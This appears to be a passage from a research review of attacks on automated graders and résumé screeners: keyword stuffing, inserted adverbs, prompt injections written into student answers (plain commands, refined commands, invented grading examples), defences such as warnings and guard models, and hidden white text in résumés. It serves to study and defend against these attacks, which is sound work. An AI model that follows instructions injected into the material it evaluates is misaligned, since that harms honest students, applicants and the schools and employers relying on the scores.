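A school or testing company would like to know about such weaknesses before pupils do. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a way to test for them before launch, and tried it on open-source short-answer engines from a public competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). The idea is to take a pile of real answers, apply a cheating strategy to all of them, and see how much the average score rises. A related ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to

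$$\Gamma = \max_{s}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\big]$$

Here $R_1$ to $R_N$ are the real answers and $s$ is a strategy or combination of strategies. $\Gamma$ is the average number of points gained from the best combination.

The patent reports a trial with three engines and ten questions. The strategies were repeating the answer once or twice, adding 15 or 30 words from the question, and adding up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. The best combination raised one engine's scores by more than a point on average on four of the ten questions. These are probably the ASAP questions from the 2014 article, in which case all four had a maximum of 2 points and the gain was more than half the scale. Single strategies raised scores less. Repeating the answer twice raised that engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, and the other two engines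 were less susceptible. Adding words from the question raised scores somewhat on all three.

$\Gamma$ is a worst case for the school, because the tester picks the best combination after seeing the results, while a pupil would have to guess it. The winning answers would also look absurd to a reader. One remedy in the patent is to flag answers more than four standard deviations longer than average. This limit is loose, because three copies of an average-length answer would exceed it only if the standard deviation were less than half the average length.

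In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) replaced the whole answer with nonsense. They generated 25,000 nonsense answers to the ASAP questions, including lists of relevant nouns, correct answers with the words in random order, and strings of random letters. A grader based on counts of letter and word sequences gave zero to about 77% of them on average, while a neural network gave zero to only 53%. Up to 60% of the shuffled answers got some credit. The sequence-counting grader gave the random letters in the title full marks on a chemistry question, because "ns", "nv" and "kg" are common in good answers to it.

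Ding and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the first automated grader information about the grammatical relations between words, but its rejection rate improved by less than 2% on average. A spelling filter stopped much of the random text but also caught about 3.6% of genuine answers, so a teacher would have to check roughly one genuine answer in 28 by hand. It would not stop a keyword list, because every word in the list is real. Another filter, which rejected any answer containing a word absent from the training answers, caught more of the nonsense but also rejected over half of the genuine answers. The most effective fix was to add shuffled answers, marked as zero, to the training data, but this did not fully solve the problem.

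Some keyword-stuffed answers are correct. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, a 2025 study of medical short answers, simulated test takers who didn't know the answer, partly by drawing words at random from the patient description. Three of the 15,814 simulated responses were identical to real answers that had received credit.

Students can find these weaknesses without these tools. In 2020 Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, in *Fooling it*, let a university class use a BERT-based grader for a week. The students could submit answers and see only the grades. The grader accepted 44 of their 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%, including "Because Chewbacca eats plant water" as the reason a seed's root grows first. The students tended to stop once they had found a reliable trick, so this figure probably understates the weakness. Of the 14 who wrote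 comments, six had worked out that the grader relied mainly on keywords. The researchers excluded from the figures one submission that was an attempt to run code on the server.

### Inserted adjectives and adverbs

A teacher would notice "Chewbacca" in an answer at a glance. Filighera's group next looked for a manipulation that a teacher might miss. *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2022) describes their attempt, which adds a single adjective or adverb to a wrong answer.

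The attack starts before the exam, while the grader is still giving feedback on practice work. The attacker takes wrong answers that the grader has rejected and inserts common adjectives before nouns and common adverbs before verbs. The researchers took these from the most frequent adjectives and adverbs in a large collection of English texts, leaving out words such as "not" that might make a wrong answer right. The attacker notes which words most often turn a fail into a pass, and a student then only has to remember a few of them for the exam.

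The researchers tested this on BERT and another language model, T5, which they had trained to grade science answers from American primary and middle schools and to do three similar tasks. The attack lowered accuracy by 8 to 22 percentage points. On the science answers, it did slightly more damage to BERT than did TextFooler, a well-known attack that needs the model's confidence scores. But the search could try word after word in every position until something worked. A student gets one attempt at each answer and has to choose the words in advance, so the gain in an exam would probably be smaller.

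Most of the words that worked best were either much more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones in the training data, or almost absent from it. "Completely" was among the ten best adverbs. Before the insertion, the grader had typically put the chance of being incorrect at 45 to 65% for the answers it later passed, whereas it was at least 80% confident in its label for most answers. Sending low-confidence answers to a person, as Texas does, would therefore have caught many of the answers that were wrongly passed.

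That person might not recognise the manipulation. In a small test, seven experienced university graders rated how natural, correct and suspicious answers seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four saw 30 unaltered answers, and the other three saw the same answers with a word inserted. All seven knew that some answers might contain an attempt to fool a grading program.

The graders found the altered answers less natural but no more suspicious. They wanted to act on a suspicion in 5 of 90 judgements of altered answers, compared with 14 of 120 judgements of honest ones. With so few graders, the study could have missed a slight rise in suspicion, but these figures give no reason to expect graders to notice altered answers often enough to be useful. Graders who saw only honest work tended to suspect answers that were wrong or badly written. One grader said it was hard to tell unnatural wording from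 bad English. A student would probably also insert the extra word more naturally than the program did.

A reader can find a sentence odd without suspecting the pupil of cheating. Measures of noticing should distinguish the two, because only suspicion helps against cheating.

### Do readers notice altered wording?

The largest study of the question is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). The researchers used nine published attacks that change individual words to fool programs that label film and business reviews as positive or negative. They recruited 378 adults, about half through the paid survey site Prolific and the rest through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Each participant first judged five altered and five original reviews, none longer than 50 words.

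Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. The rate ranged from 46.5% for the least conspicuous attack to 68.5% for the most conspicuous, so none of the nine came close to passing for ordinary writing. Some of those hits must have been luck, since people also accused one original in five. If a reader either truly recognises an alteration or guesses as they would on an original, the share truly recognised is

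$$d = \frac{0.603 - 0.214}{1 - 0.214} \approx 0.50$$

or about half.

Participants in the study were also asked to point to the changed words. They found 45.28% of these words in texts they had already called altered, and 52.38% in a separate task where they knew how many to look for. They recognized altered texts more often when the texts were less clear, calling 86.8% of the least clear ones computer-altered but only 25.5% of the clearest.

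It is less clear whether grammatical errors raised suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that they did not, but this depends on how one reads a table. Participants labeled altered texts as computer-altered 73.0% of the time when the answer about grammar was "no", and 44.6% when it was "yes". The researchers take "no" to mean that the participant saw no errors, but the question on the form was whether the text respected the rules of grammar. If "no" was an answer to that question, bad grammar raised suspicion considerably. A grammar checker was no substitute for the participants, since it found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw the original alongside said that the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

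Some of the attacks also changed what the reviews meant. People gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the altered texts. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the program's new label may often have been correct. Changing the meaning would be a serious problem for a spammer, whose message has to survive, but not for a student with a wrong answer, who would benefit if the alteration happened to make it right.

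### Why similarity scores cannot replace readers

Researchers often skip the readers and let a program check that an altered text is close enough to the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only six earlier attack papers that had tested both meaning and naturalness on people, and five of those used fewer than ten participants. The usual automatic check turns each text into a list of numbers, $u$ for the original and $v$ for the altered version, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

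$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject with nearly the same words tend to score high, even when their meanings are opposite, as with "the film was good" and "the film was bad". The score also doesn't measure whether the new wording is odd.

The same problem occurs outside education. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests against several word-changing attacks. Requests altered by one attack had similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets, but the paper warns that such scores do not guarantee that a request is still valid or harmful.

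### From survey participants to a tired marker

Readers are therefore the better measure, but survey participants are in a different position from a marker. Those in the Dyrmishi study had just read a definition of computer-altered text, half of the first texts they saw were altered, and the form asked them whether each text had been altered. A teacher marking 150 answers is looking for the right content and is used to strange sentences from honest pupils.

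False alarms are a bigger problem for the teacher too. With half the texts altered, about 74% of the participants' accusations would be correct. Suppose instead that one answer in a hundred is altered and that the teacher is exactly as perceptive as they were. The share of her suspicions that are correct is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.603}{0.01 \times 0.603 + 0.99 \times 0.214} \approx 0.03$$

A teacher whose accusations were wrong 97 times out of 100 would soon stop making them. Teachers do have the advantage of knowing how each pupil usually writes, and they may see thirty answers to the same question. Still, 60% looks more like an upper limit for the classroom than an estimate, at least where the change is only a word or two.

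*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) is the closest thing to a recent replication. Readers tried to recognise altered research papers and then, once they knew a paper had been altered, to find the altered paragraph. Their success varied greatly with the type of change. Synonym swaps were hard to find even with the warning, a less encouraging finding than the Dyrmishi result. Length may explain part of the difference, because a few odd words stand out more in a 50-word review than in a whole paper. A pupil's answer is also short, but an odd word may stand out less there because the surrounding prose is often odd too.

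### Graders in 2025 and 2026

The graders in the 2014 to 2022 experiments are now out of date. A keyword list or memorised adverb that worked on BERT may not work on the large language models that have replaced many of them, although most evaluators in the ELOQUENT exercise still scored irrelevant answers too highly. Pupils doing homework unsupervised can also now ask a chatbot, which is less conspicuous than keyword stuffing and hardly more difficult, since the chatbot will usually supply a correct and fluent answer with no stray words at the end.

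Some products also give the teacher a more definite role than Edgenuity did. Vantage's *Updating Scores on Flagged Writing Assigned by Teachers* (2026) explains how a teacher can open a flagged piece of writing and replace the scores from the company's IntelliMetric engine with her own. The flags direct her attention to odd work, but only when the engine detects it. BrainPOP, which makes educational videos and quizzes, shows the AI's suggested score only to the teacher, who can change it, so pupils get no instant grade from which to learn how the program scores answers. A busy teacher can still accept every suggested score without reading the answers.

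Other schools seem to have kept something like the Edgenuity arrangement. In an opinion piece for CT Mirror, a Connecticut news site, a student describes getting one point out of three on two psychology questions because an AI tool took "at least one" piece of evidence to mean only one. The score went straight into the school's gradebook, and the teacher corrected it after the student sent a three-paragraph email.

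## Instructions to the grader written into student answers

A grader built on a large language model can follow instructions that a pupil writes into an answer, because the model's makers trained it to act on written instructions and it receives the school's instructions and the pupil's answer in the same piece of text. Edgenuity's program counted keywords, so a pupil who asked it for full marks would have gained nothing unless the request contained a keyword.

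This text, the prompt, usually tells the model that it is grading an exam and then gives the question, the pupil's answer, a reference answer and the marking rubric. A teacher would see these as separate documents by different people, but the model receives them as one long sequence of word fragments, from which it calculates what should come next. Labels and brackets can mark where the answer starts and stops, but they are also text, and a pupil can type them too. Training makes a model more likely to act on some sentences than on others, but no hard barrier separates the real rubric from a new one that a pupil writes into an answer.

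In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They looked at attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the prompt feeds into the model's next step. When an answer contained a command to the grader, the weight on the rubric fell about five times as much as the weight on other parts of the prompt, and the command received more weight than the rubric.

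### A student who knows nothing about the grader

Most of the study is about scores. The attacker is a student who submits each answer once and does not know the rubric, the prompt or which model grades it. The student also doesn't know the questions in advance, so one prepared text has to work on all of them. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of injection on five graders, using 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each.

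The simplest instructions are plain commands. The researchers wrote five by hand. Two claim that the rubric or the correct answer has changed, one replaces the question with a trivial sum, one demands full credit, and one tells the grader to act as a lenient teacher.

The second kind is a command refined using the grader's scores. Another language model writes a command, the grader scores a batch of practice answers with the command added, and the other model uses those scores to revise the command. Each round keeps the best version so far.

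The third kind is a series of 32 invented grading examples, with no command. Each has a question, an answer of any quality, full marks and a justification. In the example the paper prints, the answer is blank, but the justification praises its technical detail. Teachers sometimes put real examples into the prompt to show the model how strictly to grade, and invented ones can make it grade more or less strictly in the same way.

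The study counted an attempt as successful if the score rose at all. On average, 56.9% of attempts succeeded, but the rate varied widely by grader. Plain commands raised every score on Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, and about 88% of scores on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only about 5% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On two of the four question sets, Claude scored answers with a refined command lower than the same answers without it, by 6 to 8% of the scale. A failed attempt can therefore lower a student's mark without any person noticing the attempt. The invented examples worked better on Claude, raising nearly half of its scores.

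The refined commands did worse than the handwritten ones, even on Gemini 3 Flash, the grader that had supplied the feedback. The researchers think this is because the feedback was only a number, which gave too little information about why a version failed.

### Warnings, guard models and filters

A school can add a warning to the prompt, for example that the answer is untrusted and that the grader should ignore any instructions in it. It can also run a guard model, a separate program that checks each answer for injections before the grader scores it. The table shows the share of scores that rose in the study with each defence, averaged over the four question sets. It includes PIGuard, the best of the guard models.

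| Grader | Plain command, no defence | Plain command, warning | Plain command, PIGuard | Invented examples, warning | Invented examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

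Warnings helped against plain commands on most graders but barely on Llama. They made practically no difference against the invented examples on Qwen, where about 85% of scores had risen without a warning, perhaps because a warning to ignore instructions does not obviously apply to text that contains none. A warning's position may also matter. In the attention measurements, one placed before the student's answer cut the weight on the injected command by 54.5%, while two placed after it cut the weight by about 30%.

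PIGuard's recall was 93.9% for plain commands, 88.0% for refined ones and 78.1% for invented examples. It caught every plain command in the short answers, and nearly all its misses were in the essays, where it caught only about three quarters. A rival guard, OSS-Guard, was much narrower, with a recall of 95.8% for plain commands but 6.5% for refined ones and 3.3% for invented examples.

PIGuard also rarely flagged honest students, with a false positive rate of roughly 0.4% on ordinary answers in the plain-command test. If one answer in a hundred contained a plain command, about 70% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 3% for the hypothetical teacher who looks for odd adjectives. The figures in the table assume that every flagged answer gets exactly the score it would have had without the injection, but in practice somebody has to regrade it.

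In *SteadyEval*, Anghel, Craciun and colleagues (2026) instead tried a filter, a second model that rewrites each answer without the injection and passes it to the grader. They used 428 answers from two university exams, with Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the grader. Four kinds of plain command raised the scores by an average of 1.23 points on a scale from 1 to 10. With the filter, the average change was −0.05 points.

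The test was easy for the filter, which had trained on the same two exams and the same four attacks. In three of the four attacks, delimiters around the injected text labelled it as a student attack, which a real student would not do. The filter also hurt honest students in the computer networking exam, where the grader's average error on unaltered answers, compared with human markers, rose from 2.59 to 3.27 points and the filtered scores tended to be too low. Anghel and colleagues point out that networking answers are often terse, so a filter that drops one protocol name can lose the student a mark.

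### Much smaller effects on the strongest models

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Wharton business school, seems to contradict the 56.9%. The researchers ran about 40,000 gradings of 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. They used two plain commands, one a single sentence and the other a long paragraph that claims authority over all other instructions, and put each at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Each model graded every version of each paper ten times, including the version without an injection.

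Injection raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, then their companies' leading models. On GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, the average increase was nearly 20 points. The long paragraph worked better than the single sentence, up to six times better on GPT-4o mini.

Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the stronger models. Its scores rose by more than 10 points when the long command appeared at the beginning or middle of a research paper, but the same command had no effect at the end.

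The models' feedback rarely mentioned the injections they had found. Only 1.4% of gradings by the three leading models mentioned one, and none by GPT-4o mini did. A teacher who reads the feedback but not the student's answer would therefore almost never learn of a failed attempt. Successful attempts may be easier to spot in the feedback. Li and colleagues noticed that when an injection worked, the grader's explanation often gave the updated instructions as the reason for the higher score. As a second check, they looked for such explanations in the grader's output.

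In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) mainly examined whether language models could help mark Estonia's school-leaving essays. They also added a one-sentence instruction to the grader at the end of 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial exam, then had GPT-4.1 grade them with no protection against such instructions. Scores rose by 2 to 16 points on a 27-point scale, with an average increase of 6.43.

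GPT-4.1 gave the whole year group an average of about 17.8 points, so if the 100 essays were typical, the sentence gained some 70% of the marks still available. The researchers call this test unsystematic and say that a human in the process would probably catch such a sentence.

The human would have to read the essay, though, because comparing scores might not be enough. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay, the grade is the average, and a third person steps in if the marks differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which a machine replaces one of the two. If the 30% refers to the full scale, the average gain from an injection, 6.43 points out of 27 (24%), would stay below the limit, and the student would keep about 3.2 extra points. A human marker would catch the injection by reading the essay through to its last sentence.

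### Measuring ordinary noise

Some of the disagreement between these studies is about what to count. A success rate for score injections has the general form

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a_i') - f(a_i) \ge \tau\big]$$

where $a_i$ is an original answer, $a_i'$ is the same answer with the injection, $f$ is the grader's score, and $\tau$ is the smallest rise that counts. Li and colleagues counted any rise. Anghel and colleagues set $\tau$ at 2 points out of 10. The Wharton and Estonian studies report the average rise instead.

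With a warning in the prompt, the invented examples raised 73% of GPT-5 mini's scores, but the average gain was only 12% of the scale, or about a third of a point on a three-point question. That may be enough for a student near a pass mark, but for most others it is not worth risking a disciplinary hearing.

An attack's measured success rate can also include ordinary noise, because language models often give the same text different scores when they grade it more than once. Suppose a grader's score is right half the time, one point too high a quarter of the time, and one point too low a quarter of the time. If it grades every answer twice, some second scores will be higher than the first even though the answers haven't changed.

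| Change before the second grading | Any rise | Rise of 2 or more | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 6% | 0 |
| An injection that does nothing | 31% | 6% | 0 |
| An injection worth exactly one point | 69% | 31% | +1 |

In the example, a useless injection appears to succeed 31% of the time. Without the first row, a reader could not tell that the second row shows a complete failure. Researchers therefore have to regrade unaltered answers and report how often those scores rise. Averaging several gradings makes chance differences smaller but also makes exact ties rarer, so it does not solve the problem if any rise still counts as a success. If each score in the example were the average of five gradings, the useless injection would appear to succeed 41% of the time.

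Real graders can be at least this noisy. *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades*, a post on the blog Wondering About AI, reports a 3-point spread on a 10-point scale when models graded the same essay 20 times without a rubric. With a detailed rubric, the strongest model's scores almost always stayed within a point.

Li and colleagues graded each answer five times but did not report how often the scores of unaltered answers rose. Noise seems to have been modest, because adding a warning to the prompt changed the scores of ordinary answers by less than 1% on average. If the graders awarded whole points, an average of five scores on these questions moves in steps of at least 5% of the scale, so at most one ordinary answer in five can have changed. If so, most of the 56.9% is not noise. The 22% for Gemini 3 Flash with PIGuard calls for some caution, because the guard missed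 only about 6% of the plain commands and the paper does not explain the rest of the 22%.

The Wharton report includes ten gradings of each unaltered paper, which serve as a proper control. The Estonian test has no control, but noise cannot explain why all 100 scores rose by at least 2 points, because it would have lowered some of them.

*SteadyEval* shows that a threshold and a fixed random setting are not enough either. With the filter in place, the average change was almost zero, but between 27% and 36% of attacks counted as successes, depending on the type. The researchers had set the model to always choose its most likely output, so the same text would get the same score. Presumably the filter left slightly different versions of an answer after removing different attacks, and the grader's score rose or fell with the wording. The success rate counts only the increases. In such a case,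 the right control is to make a harmless edit, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, rather than to grade identical text twice.

### Why the results differ

When similar models are compared, the two main studies agree more closely than their headline numbers do. The 56.9% figure is an average over two small open models and the lighter versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, while the 2.6-point figure comes from the companies' leading models. In both studies, Claude resisted plain commands and the small models followed them.

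The invented examples explain another part of the gap. They were the only attack that worked well on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Wharton report did not test anything like them, so its low figure applies only to plain commands.

Answer length probably matters too, though none of the studies isolates its effect. A paragraph of commands can be longer than a short answer, but it is a tiny part of a research paper. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on longer papers, even though one might expect the extra text to dilute the command.

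Prompt layout may help explain the Estonian result. The essay came last in that study's prompt, so the injected sentence was the last thing GPT-4.1 received before scoring. Li and colleagues put the answer in the middle, followed by the reference answer and the rubric. The Estonian researchers also graded each of nine criteria in a separate request, which gave the sentence nine chances to affect each essay's scores.

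### Attacks that need the model and the question

*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes far more generous assumptions about the attacker. It tests attacks on seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version, a program uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of 20 word fragments that pushes the model towards the desired grade, refining it up to 500 times. The program optimises the string for a particular grading prompt, which already contains the question, the reference solution and the answer. The experiments took at least 300 hours on a cluster of 32 high-end graphics processors.

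A student in an exam has none of this and would not need it. A single handwritten role-play instruction achieved average success rates of 38 to 49% on the five datasets, compared with 15 to 28% for the optimised strings.

Even the handwritten version had an advantage that a student would lack, because the researchers put it at the end of the grading prompt and a student can only write inside the answer box. On one set of maths problems, it succeeded 49% of the time at the end of the prompt, but 15% to 30% of the time when it was next to the student's answer.

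*GradingAttack* also describes the optimised strings as better camouflaged, which could mislead readers into thinking that teachers would miss them. The paper measures camouflage by whether the grader's overall accuracy stays about the same, and one way to keep it there is to turn some right answers wrong while turning wrong ones right. No student would gain from that. It might deceive an administrator who checks only accuracy statistics, but a teacher who opened the answer would see stray word fragments at the end.

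### What a student could use

The plain command is the most realistic of these attacks. It takes a minute to write, needs no feedback, works on any question, and spreads easily between students. It is also about the most conspicuous manipulation a student could choose, because even honest students who write odd sentences don't tell the marker that the rubric has changed. I expect markers would notice a visible command in a short answer close to 100% of the time, although none of these studies measured this. In a long essay, a tired marker might skip the paragraph containing the command. A student may also hide the text, as some job applicants do in their résumés.

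A command to the grader also leaves lasting evidence. It stays in the school's files, and anyone who later searches a year's answers for words like "rubric" will find it, whereas a memorised adverb doesn't prove that a student cheated. The attack therefore suits homework that nobody reads, on a platform that runs a cheap model.

The refined command looks the same to a teacher as one written by hand, and it takes more work. Refining it requires repeated scores, which an exam does not give but a practice website might. A student could also set up a grader at home and refine the command on that, as the researchers did. Since their refined command performed worse than one written by hand, there is little reason to do this. That could change if graders explained their scores, because the attacker would then know what to fix.

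The invented examples are the strongest attack on a well-defended model and the easiest to stop. If the other 31 resemble the one in the paper, the examples total about 2,500 words. Typing them in an exam would take more than an hour, so the student must be able to paste. A teacher who expects three sentences would know from the length alone that something was wrong. A length limit on the answer box would prevent the attack on short-answer questions. It would be less effective for long essays or uploaded files, where a shorter run of examples might fit, but the study did not report how many examples the attack needs.

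Cruder tricks may still work on a model that ignores injected instructions. In the tests by Wondering About AI, both versions of GPT-5.2 ignored the instructions that GPT-4o mini obeyed. But when a mediocre essay contained fancy vocabulary, phrases from the rubric and an invented Stanford study, three of the four models gave it 10 out of 10, including one version of GPT-5.2. The other GPT-5.2 version raised its score by more than 1.5 points. This was a parent's experiment on one essay, but it suggests that a student trying to fool a recent model would do better with BABEL-style writing than with injected instructions, and would find it easier to explain to a teacher.

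### Newer models and real classrooms

The little evidence on later models points the same way. *Students are adversaries*, a July 2026 post on the practitioner's blog mpt.solutions, reports a test of 12 handwritten attacks in quiz answers with no correct content. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all 12, with or without a warning in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5, at about a tenth of the price, resisted 11 without the warning and all 12 with it. The attack that succeeded restated the rubric as if describing what the answer had said, rather than giving the grader a command.

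Twelve attempts are too few to show that a grader is safe, because one that fell for a fifth of such attacks would still have about a 7% chance of resisting all twelve. But the comparison does show how a school could lose its protection without noticing if its supplier switched to a cheaper model. The blog's grader also prevents any injection from awarding more than the maximum mark, because the model only decides whether each criterion is met and ordinary code adds up the marks.

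Evidence that students use such instructions is more limited than the laboratory evidence. The real cases that Wanjura and colleagues mention involve researchers hiding instructions in manuscripts under peer review, not students. mpt.solutions describes a quiz grader at Dartmouth College that nobody tricked into giving credit, but those quizzes were optional and did not count towards a grade, so students had nothing to gain by tricking it.

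A professor, rather than a student, wrote the best-documented classroom injection. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) describes how Jason Gibson, who teaches history at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid an instruction in an exam question to catch students who pasted the question into a chatbot. The instruction was to include the word "Madagascar" regardless of context, according to 설's Korean news report *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* (2026). Of 35 students, 32 handed in an answer about the Industrial Revolution that mentioned Madagascar. Two appealed, and Gibson upheld one appeal.

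Gibson's trap worked, whatever chatbots the students used, because they had apparently not read what they handed in. One answer said that Madagascar had "flowed sideways through the afternoon". A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot and copies out the scores is in the same position as those students. Wondering About AI cites an Anthropic report in which users handed most of the work to the model in nearly half of the conversations about grading on Claude's website.

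## Hidden text in résumés

Any teacher who opens an exam answer can see a command to the grader, but a job applicant can hide a similar command in a résumé so that the screening program receives it and the recruiter sees nothing unusual. The Star (2025) cites a World Economic Forum figure that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés.

Researchers know much more about how often applicants hide text than about how often students write commands into their answers, because a recruitment software company let them search almost 200,000 real résumés. About 1% contained hidden text that seemed intended to influence a program, and most of that text was a list of skills or experience rather than a command.

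### Two texts in one file

A PDF file is essentially a list of drawing instructions, each giving some characters and their position, font, size and colour. A viewer follows these instructions to draw the page. A résumé parser, which turns the file into text for a database or a language model, typically collects the characters and discards the rest. A recruiter therefore can't see a white word on a white page, but the parser extracts it like any other word.

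Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, describe four ways to exploit this difference. With an ordinary PDF editor, an applicant can match the text to the background colour, shrink it to about one point, place it off the page or behind another object, or put it in a layer that the viewer does not display. Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, report that the applicant used very small white text in every real case they identified at the job site Indeed.

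Whether a reviewer notices hidden text depends on which version of the résumé they read. OODA Loop's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It* describes how Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a command to ChatGPT at the bottom of an engineer's résumé only because he had turned all the text black. Some parsers also expose hidden text, while others pass it on or garble it, according to Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025). Applicants usually can't tell which kind of parser an employer uses.

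Hidden skills are harder to catch than hidden commands. A list of programming languages looks normal in the text extracted from a programmer's résumé and is invisible on the page, so someone has to compare the two to notice that it was hidden.

Hidden text in a résumé is a non-suspicious input, one of the action spaces that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish. The applicant writes the whole document, so there is no original to compare it with, and the page only has to look like a normal résumé. A limit on the size of the change would make little sense. White text on a white page changes no pixels, yet it can add an entire job advertisement to the text the parser extracts. If nobody opens the file, the action space is unconstrained. If a recruiter reads the extracted text, that text also has to look normal, so the applicant can hide a modest list of skills but not a command.

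### Two detectors for hidden text

Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, which supplied the résumés, and built two detectors for text a person could not see.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) starts with four simple rules. It flags text smaller than about 4 points, text whose colour is close to the background, areas where the pixels barely vary, and text that leaves almost no ink on the page. For colour, it calculates

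$$d=\sqrt{(r-r_0)^2+(g-g_0)^2+(b-b_0)^2}$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the red, green and blue values of the text and $r_0$, $g_0$ and $b_0$ are those of the background, each from 0 to 255. Black text on white has a distance of about 442, and the detector flags anything below 15. Only about 2% of résumés break any of the rules. For those, a language model, GPT-5, reads the flagged passages and decides whether they are an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting.

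The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) gives GPT-5 pictures of the pages along with the extracted text and prompts it to identify text missing from the pictures. This can catch hiding methods that no rule covers, but the model sometimes mislabels clearly visible text as hidden. Very long résumés also took too long to process.

Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés. The researchers checked some of these by hand.

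| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Weighting each row by its size gives the precision of each detector:

$$\text{HCD: }\frac{517\times 1.00+276\times 0.60}{793}\approx 86.1\%\qquad \text{VDA: }\frac{517+41}{602}\approx 92.7\%$$

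HCD's false alarms were mostly decorative text, leftover watermarks and odd headers. It found about 683 manipulated résumés, compared with VDA's 558. HCD took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per file, while VDA took almost 25 seconds and cost $0.0134. Processing the full collection would cost about $20 with HCD and $2,680 with VDA, so the researchers used HCD.

They call the resulting count a conservative lower bound, which is only partly right. HCD misses some manipulated résumés, which lowers the count, but about 14% of its flags are wrong, which raises it. The check of 100 unflagged résumés is also too small to show how many were missed. Finding none in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 3% of the unflagged résumés would be more than both detectors found together.

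### What the résumés contained

The 196,682 résumés came from two datasets. One has 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's applicant-matching product and covers July 2024 to November 2025. The other has 113,405 résumés from the applicant tracking systems in which several employers store applications, and covers July 2019 to December 2025. HCD flagged 2,030 résumés, 993 in the matching data (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking data (0.91%).

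In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was what Zhang and colleagues call data injection and contained no commands. Applicants most often hid skills, but other examples included work experience, certificates and requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. The Edgenuity pupils used the same kind of keyword stuffing, but a job applicant can make the keywords invisible on the page.

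Hiding text in résumés also predates screening by language models. The researchers found hidden skills and experience in résumés from 2019, when the likely target was a keyword search. Keywords may remain popular because they suit almost any system. Many screening programs first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A hidden skill goes into the skills field, but a command that fits none of the fields may never reach a language model.

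Commands appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching data and 4.3% of those in the tracking data. That is roughly 140 résumés in all, or one in 1,400. About 60% of the commands combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then supplying a verdict. None was a computer-optimised string like those in *GradingAttack*.

Other counts vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, put the rate at Indeed at no less than about 0.01%, but they looked only for commands, so their figure should be compared with hireEZ's one in 1,400, not its 1%. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates a rate of 1% for hidden text of any kind, while the staffing company ManpowerGroup detects it in around 10% of the résumés it scans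 with AI. Harmless hidden text does not obviously explain ManpowerGroup's figure, since only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés broke any of HCD's rules.

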